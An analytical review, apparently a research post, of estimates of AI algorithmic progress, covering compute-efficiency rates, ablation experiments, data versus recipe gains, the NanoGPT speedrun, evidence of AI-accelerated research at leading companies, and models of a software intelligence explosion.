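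*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the newest estimate, which is lower again at 2.5-fold per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This is an average of four rates from earlier work. It leaves out Scher's result and the sixfold estimate but includes a training experiment that found only about 9% a year from improvements that help equally at every scale. The average is therefore low more because of the choice of sources than because of any sign that progress has slowed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold.

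| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | first stage of training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | length of tasks | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 combined tests | 6× | 1–50× (95%, across families) |
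| Scher | catching up with an existing level | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Ho's review | all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | average of four earlier rates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Some of the estimates agree closely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of about 8 months from Ho and Besiroglu's study, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and 7½ months from the running costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the 7½-month figure is for the price of getting answers from a model and the 8-month figure is for training, and the two could easily have differed.

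### Differences between companies

Ho and Besiroglu's equation assumes that all models released on the same day have equally good software. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that some companies clearly have better methods than others, and that ignoring this can bias the estimate of software progress in either direction. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the software's effect to the data, and the estimate is too low. If good software lets a company lead with less data, the estimate is too high.

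Whitfill roughly estimated how large the error could be, using the exponent that describes the benefit of more data. This exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold software fixed, but it was about 0.04 in Ho and Besiroglu's study. Calculating the growth rate of data efficiency involves dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. If the same error applied to the whole estimate, compute needs would halve every 76 months instead of every 8.4, and efficiency would grow by about 12% a year instead of 170%.

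In the Epoch AI review, Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But the ninefold figure is weak. Whitfill describes it as a first pass because the studies could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and Besiroglu's team attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The sixfold estimate also avoids part of the problem because it measures the benefit of compute within model families that share the same software. However, that measurement uses only 12 models, all made by one company.

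Fixed-level lines can also make a difference between companies look like progress over time. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with a fifth of the compute. This fivefold gap reflects one company being more efficient than the other. Treating it as a month of software progress would imply a 244-million-fold (5¹²) improvement over a year.

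### Missing compute

Many leading companies don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it or leave the model out. Errors distort fixed-level lines the most, because a model is more likely to set a record if its compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold per year because of a few wrong entries in a database. With only the most reliable compute figures, the median was 13-fold. OpenAI's o1 was left out, but it would have reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, so including it could make the line for that level less steep.

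The figures also miss some compute when developers train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, so it would appear as a 33-fold improvement in software. Scher includes distillation because it reduces the compute needed to match an existing model. But it can't explain how the best models get better, since it needs a more capable model to copy.

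Ho and Denain's team excluded the models they knew to be distilled. With those models included, the estimate was about fivefold instead of sixfold, so distillation may distort the results less than the DistilBERT example suggests. But companies don't always disclose distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the data.

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out the large gains from post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills and behaviour. For example, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about ten times as efficient on some science and mathematics tests.

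The test scores in later estimates reflect some of these gains, but the estimates mostly leave out post-training compute, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are. Scher thinks this compute was below 10% of pre-training compute for nearly all the models in the data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives a similar share for o1, but also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that pace it would soon match pre-training compute, so leaving it out could seriously distort estimates for later reasoning models, though it hardly mattered for early ones. Training figures also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer.

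### Tuning to tests

Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and test questions can leak into training data. Either can raise a model's test scores more than it improves the model's performance on other tasks, so progress looks faster than it is. Ho accepts this but would lower the estimates only slightly, because models can apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

Scher's index may also exaggerate progress because it includes recent tests of using software tools. Hardly anyone was training models for that skill two years earlier, so older models do badly on these tests. Scher replies that it makes sense to judge models on the tasks people now want done. That is a reasonable way to measure what users get, but it makes the rate harder to compare with rates from older tests.

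### Does the record show exponential growth?

*From AGI to ASI* describes algorithmic efficiency as having improved steadily and exponentially over the last decade. The estimates above mostly assume exponential improvement. Ho and Besiroglu's equation requires effective parameters and data to grow by a constant percentage each year, and fitting it only determines the percentage. Drawing a straight line on a logarithmic scale makes the same assumption. Three of Scher's lines join just two models, too few to test it.

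Ho and Besiroglu's equation explained about 91% of the variation in the results of models not used to fit it. But they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale, so an equation could predict well and still be wrong about how software improves. Versions in which the benefit of scale changes over time explained 88% to 91% of the variation.

To test whether the rate had changed, they also allowed one rate before a cutoff year and another after it, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they warned that the test was too weak to detect smaller changes. The result is still evidence against a strong slowdown, such as linear growth would produce. If efficiency had risen from 1 to 100 over nine years by the same amount each year, it would have grown 12-fold in the first year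 and by 12% in the last.

The smooth curve may also hide a few large jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by the study's estimate, with an interval of 3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI attributes another 8 to 16 months of progress to a better balance between model size and training data.

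Newer data suggest that progress has sped up, though they are weak evidence on their own. Ho and Denain's team found that the ability of the best models rose by 0.352 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 points a year afterwards. The change fell just short of their threshold for an acceleration, and their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated records that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores on each of four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. Three measures showed an acceleration. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that steepen gradually did about as well, so the data can't distinguish a single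 jump in the rate from a continuing acceleration. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

These are measures of ability, which depends on compute as well as software. Subtracting the contribution of compute gives a rough estimate for software alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold per year. With k at 0.168, that adds 0.27 points of ability a year. The remainder is 0.08 points a year before April 2024 and 0.42 afterwards, equivalent to software improving 1.6-fold and 12-fold per year. Both figures are very uncertain, partly because compute did not grow steadily. For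 example, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Even so, the average of sixfold may not describe either period well.

The record is also short. Data on language models are sparse before 2017, and most of Scher's lines cover less than a year. The threefold rate for 2012 to 2023 and the higher rates since then can't be joined into one series, because the later estimates use different tests and include some post-training.

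Compounding a yearly rate over many years gives totals that nobody has observed. Ho and Besiroglu's rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found that hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain it.

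## Training experiments that separate the causes of AI progress

Researchers can't tell from released models which changes made training more efficient, because a new model usually combines more compute, new data and several new methods. They can separate these causes by training small models themselves. The basic experiment is an ablation, in which they train a model with and without a particular innovation, keep everything else the same, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio between the two amounts is the innovation's compute efficiency gain.

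### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used ablations to look for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and Besiroglu's rate implies. Hans Gundlach also led the study of AI prices described earlier. The team built a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The table gives the results from their revised paper of November 2026.

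| Newer part | Alternative | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | layer normalisation | 1.09× |
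| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | other schedules | under 1.05× |

Multiplying such gains together gives too high a total. When the team reverted four parts of the transformer at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, although the separate ablations had implied 3.55 times. Gundlach and his co-authors compare reverting a single part to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, and a tester would give the new engine too much credit.

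The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly. At a loss of 5.3, all the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times implied by the separate results. The team did not test mixture of experts, better datasets or better ways of splitting text into tokens, but earlier studies suggested these gave gains of about 2, 3 and 1.6 times respectively. Including them brings the total to 76 times, which is still 290 times too small.

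### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain could come from scale-dependent innovations, whose compute efficiency gain becomes larger as more compute is used. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

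C is the training compute in FLOP. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of that compute to its own. This ratio grows in proportion to C^0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. According to Epoch AI, the advantage in the paper's first version was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

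The later refinements to the transformer hardly changed the scaling exponent. It was 0.089 for a transformer with four of them removed and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The refinements reduce the compute needed for training by a similar factor at every scale.

The other scale-dependent innovation was a better balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 formula that DeepMind used to design its Chinchilla model, the developer would instead make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. At large scales, the two recommendations differ more as compute grows, so switching to the newer rule saves more compute.

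Gundlach and his co-authors extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023.

| Change | Extrapolated gain | Share of total (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Gains that are the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

This total amounts to 2.1-fold growth per year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in Ho and Besiroglu's study. The remaining 6.5-fold gap might come from better data, many small innovations that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in a decade.

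### One series of models, two growth rates

When innovations are scale-dependent, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company settles on one design, a transformer with mixture of experts, and then only increases the compute. Mixture of experts makes training about twice as efficient as for an ordinary transformer, and the example assumes that this factor is the same at every scale. The table applies the fitted curves to this company, extrapolating far beyond the range of the experiments.

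| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 240× | 2× |
| 10¹⁹ | 580× | 2× |
| 10²⁰ | 1,400× | 2× |
| 10²¹ | 3,500× | 2× |
| 10²² | 8,500× | 2× |

If the company invents nothing new but its compute grows 3.5-fold a year, its gain over an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues report, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays the same. Both measurements are correct because they use different baselines.

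The middle column grows exponentially only because compute does. If the company stopped at 10²⁰ FLOP, its gain over an LSTM would stay at 1,400-fold until someone found a better design. Measured software progress could therefore flatten when companies can no longer afford larger training runs. This resembles the variant of Hanson's explanation in which people already have a better algorithm but need bigger computers to benefit from it.

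Scarce compute could also make discoveries harder to recognise. An innovation whose benefit grows with scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment, and a researcher without enough compute for a large one may discard it.

### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so extending their curve to 2023 means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. Anson Ho, reviewing the first version for Epoch AI, found this suspicious. The effect of scale might change at larger scales, and nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check.

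A small error in the slope also causes a large error in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In the first version of the paper, extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gave a gain of over 20,000-fold, which seemed to explain nearly all of Ho and Besiroglu's estimate. The revised curves give a gain of roughly 8,000-fold at the same scale.

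The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The team tuned the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, separately for each design. But researchers have spent years working out how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Similarly, people long believed that the optimizer SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

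Even if the estimates are right, they cover innovations only through 2023 and reflect only how well a model predicts text. They leave out reasoning and most of post-training. Ho also points out that models improved during the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent innovations don't easily explain. He thinks better data is the likelier cause.

The transformer's advantage quadrupled across the range that the team tested, so the evidence that it grows is fairly convincing within that range. The size of the advantage in the largest models is much less certain, and so is the team's estimate that two innovations account for 88% of progress.

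### Better data or better algorithms

Gundlach's team trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not detect progress from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers used to train on raw web pages and now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Developers also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending reflects how much developers value data, but it doesn't measure how much compute better data saves.

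Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the saving. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public collection of text and one public training recipe, which includes the model's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the other settings. They then combined recipes and data from different years to train models, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

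The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, whose developers published their methods. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers train a separate model to select the text that helps most. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests instead.

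At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The effects were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a combined gain of about 44-fold.

| Source | Gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipes | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | 44× | 1.88× |

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the progress. The combined rate of about 1.9-fold per year is well below most estimates from released models. These totals come from comparing only the first year with the last, so they give an average rate and can't show whether progress was exponential.

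Patel and Han doubt the split would be the same for the largest models. A small model has little room for what it learns, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text. A large one may do better with far more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to repeat it dozens of times. They also think measuring progress by compute efficiency undervalues work on the models themselves. Much of that work let developers use more compute by stopping large training runs from failing or running out of memory.

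Some other evidence suggests that the effect is smaller at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. However, the makers of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

How developers use the data also matters. Gundlach (2026) notes in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. A later replication matched the smallest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the tokens, but it used fresh text throughout. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, in the same quantity, would have given a two- to fourfold gain. The educational web pages in the replication may also have raised the model's score on that test more than its general ability, because they resembled the test. Patel and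 Han's tests could favour newer data for the same reason.

Progress from data could run out because filtering can improve a fixed collection of text only so much, and the supply of human writing grows slowly. Synthetic text may overcome these limits, but Patel and Han did not test whether it does.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The experiments so far mostly compare old methods with new ones after the fact. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, instead records each improvement as someone makes it. According to the rules on its project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the text. The models have about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2, so scale stays nearly constant, as do the hardware and data.

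| Date | Record time | Improvement since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | 2.0× in 4.5 months |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | 4.4× in 1.3 months |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | 1.7× in 2 months |
| July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost none in 6 months |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.33 minutes | 1.3× in about 3 months |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 1.6× in about 5 months |
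| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | 1.1× in about 3 months |

The plateau and the autumn figure come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and the March figure comes from METR (2026). The latest record is 77.5 seconds, down from 79.7. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* credits this record to an automated research system built by the company Recursive.

A single exponential curve fits the record times badly. Contestants became 15 times as fast in under eight months, up to January 2025. The record then barely changed for half a year before falling again, more slowly than at first. Over the seventeen months after January 2025, contestants became only 2.3 times as fast, or about 1.8 times per year.

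The early burst came mostly from existing methods. METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026 and found that only one of the first twenty used an idea invented for the competition. That idea was Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. Other early contestants applied published methods or installed newer software. About a third of the later records used new ideas. Over the whole period, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. METR used an AI model to help sort the records, and the boundaries between these groups are partly a matter of judgement.

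This backlog makes a yearly rate hard to define. The speedrun improved 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, or about 6.5-fold per year, but it started from an imitation of a 2019 model, and contestants quickly applied several years of other people's research. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach therefore counts from 2019 and gets 1.6-fold per year. This is a fairer figure for the whole field and is close to the 1.58-fold that his training experiments imply for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the speedrun's gain came from using fewer operations, and executing the same operations faster added only about 10%.

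Falling training costs suggest a similar rate of software progress when gains from better data are included. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model to GPT-2's standard cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a 600-fold fall. Gundlach estimates that computing power per dollar improved roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing the 600-fold fall by ten leaves a 60-fold improvement from software, or 1.8-fold per year, close to Patel and Han's figure of 1.9. The original cost of training GPT-2 is uncertain, so the match may be partly luck.

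The speedrun's methods also work on somewhat larger models, with slightly smaller gains. In January 2025, the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, applied them to a model with 350 million parameters and cut its training time 12-fold, from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, compared with 15-fold for the smaller model. An earlier version of the methods cut the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters 2.5-fold. Unlike the transformer, none of the methods clearly becomes more valuable with scale, and Jordan expects some of them not to work in large models at all.

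Further gains at a fixed scale can take many experiments. In a separate contest, entrants try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, and they may change little except the rule for adjusting parameters and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. By August, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a newer model had reached 2,726 steps, 9% below the human record.

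Gundlach expects the main speedrun to reach a limit eventually, but thinks efficiency could first improve by several more factors of ten if contestants are allowed to make larger changes to the design. Elapsed time may become a poor measure before then, because loading data and starting the software take up a growing share of these short runs.

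## Progress when AI does part of the research

The AI agents that lowered the speedrun record were working on a very small model. Similar agents now help build the next generation of large models inside the leading companies. If software can do the research that improves software, progress no longer depends only on how many researchers a company can hire, and growth can become faster than exponential in the economic models. Company records from late 2026 provide the first evidence on whether this has begun.

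### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, and held about 15 interviews. They measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one scale.

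Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the main result, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. From this and the other evidence, METR's staff judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

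METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Progress from software must then have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose software supplied 46% of the earlier progress and compute 54%, the split that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found for the length of task AI can complete. If the earlier rate of progress is set to 1, the total is now 1.9. If compute still contributes 0.54, software contributes 1.36, about three times as much as before. The split at Anthropic may be different, but software's speed-up is above 1.9 times for any split in which compute contributed something.

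Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. If it is right, the pace would be about 1.18 times the old one without AI, instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes progress roughly 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

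The 1.9 figure compares one average rate with another, so it can't show whether the rate jumped once or is still rising. Anthropic's previous estimate was 1.7, and METR got a higher one by adding newer, unreleased models, which hints that the rate is still rising. But 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from three extra models, though they do make a single jump less likely.

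METR also gave reasons the figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that describing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

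The 80% therefore rests on METR's judgement. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. There is no sign that the company exaggerated its speed to impress investors before its stock market debut.

### Loss curves

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text. A model with a loss of 0.90 is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely ones, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

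In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI research at OpenAI became seven times as fast. The nearly flat part of the curve covers years in which the models improved enormously through post-training, above all by learning to reason at length. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index:

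| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o1 but also a lower score. So the bend in early 2026 may partly reflect OpenAI again finding ways to improve pre-training, after two years in which most of its gains came from elsewhere.

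The shape may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord suspects this, that OpenAI admits its text sample is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that the drop since GPT-5.3 is an illusion, and it does look too large to be one.

Converting a fall in loss into a compute efficiency gain requires knowing the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. In DeepMind's formula, the removable part shrinks roughly with the 0.15th power of compute. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 would be equivalent to using about 17 times as much compute. If the floor were 0.7, the same fall would be equivalent to using about 2,500 times as much. The curve also doesn't separate the effect of better software from that of larger training runs.

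Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, replied in December with the company's own curve. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models at its end, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher AECI score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic has released. Because this is only one model, it could be the start of a steeper trend or a single large step.

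Kaplan (2026) also stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the best in the world. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These Claude models, released more than three years later, therefore took at most five times as much compute to train as GPT-4, but the difference in ability is much larger than that.

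This is strong evidence that software matters more than compute for recent models, but it doesn't show how fast software improves each year or what shape the curve has. Kaplan wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models, so estimates based on those released models understate how good the software was. That error would change the estimated rate of progress only if its size had changed over the years.

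### Research tasks

OpenAI also tracks how often its agents succeed at research tasks that staff give them. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October, working without help, the agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

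A success rate can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. Odds are a better measure, and they nearly tripled in seven months, from 0.30 to 0.85, though this compares only two dates. Staff also choose which tasks to give the agents. They may assign harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn which tasks suit the agents, which would exaggerate it.

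In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used OpenAI's earlier figures to argue that real research is much harder for AI than tests suggest. Over the first seven months of the year, agents completed 86% of tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from general test scores would suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol could succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about four hours, 16 times as long. Naam adds that Anthropic's records show AI collaborating on or leading over 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely alone.

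The part of research that AI can't yet do well seems to be mostly judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

### If AI supplied all the research

Suppose AI did all the research on software, using a fixed stock of chips. Software progress would be faster than exponential if the returns to research, r, were above 1, and would slow down if r were below 1. Many researchers call the first outcome a software intelligence explosion.

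Eth and Davidson (2025) started from this assumption of full automation. They estimated r by comparing how often efficiency had doubled in several fields with how often research input had doubled, and got values between 1 and 4. Other researchers have used the same ratio. The table takes its estimates from a list in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI. The list includes two estimates from a 2025 paper by Ho and Whitfill.

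The last column shows how much faster or slower progress would be after software had become 1,000 times as efficient. The calculation uses the idea production equation and assumes that λ is 1, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(1 − 1/r).

| Estimate | Based on | r | Range | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold gain (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.24 |
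| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.6 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 4.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 26 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 | 1–180 |

How far r is from the threshold matters a great deal. If r were 1.07, growth would technically be faster than exponential, but after a thousandfold improvement the growth rate would be only 1.6 times its starting value. Over that range, the growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary exponential. If r were 1.89, the growth rate after the same improvement would be 26 times its starting value.

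None of these ratios is evidence that software grows exponentially, because the method assumes steady growth. It also assumes that what held for human researchers will hold for AI ones.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli drops the strong assumption of full automation. In his model, research consists of many different tasks, and AI can do some share of them. Software progress raises both efficiency (the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already do) and capability (the share of tasks AI can do at all), and an explosion requires gains in both.

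If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research progress. The limit depends on α, the share of tasks automated, and σ, which measures how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, a company can do at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) times as much research as its people would do alone. If σ is 0, this is Brooks's arithmetic, and automating 90% of tasks brings at most a tenfold gain. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit for the same 90% is about 370-fold.

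If AI becomes more capable but its software doesn't become more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour never grows. More efficient software adds researchers, as population growth does in Jones's models.

Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold a year), and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part of the trend due to larger training runs, he gets 3.45, well above the threshold.

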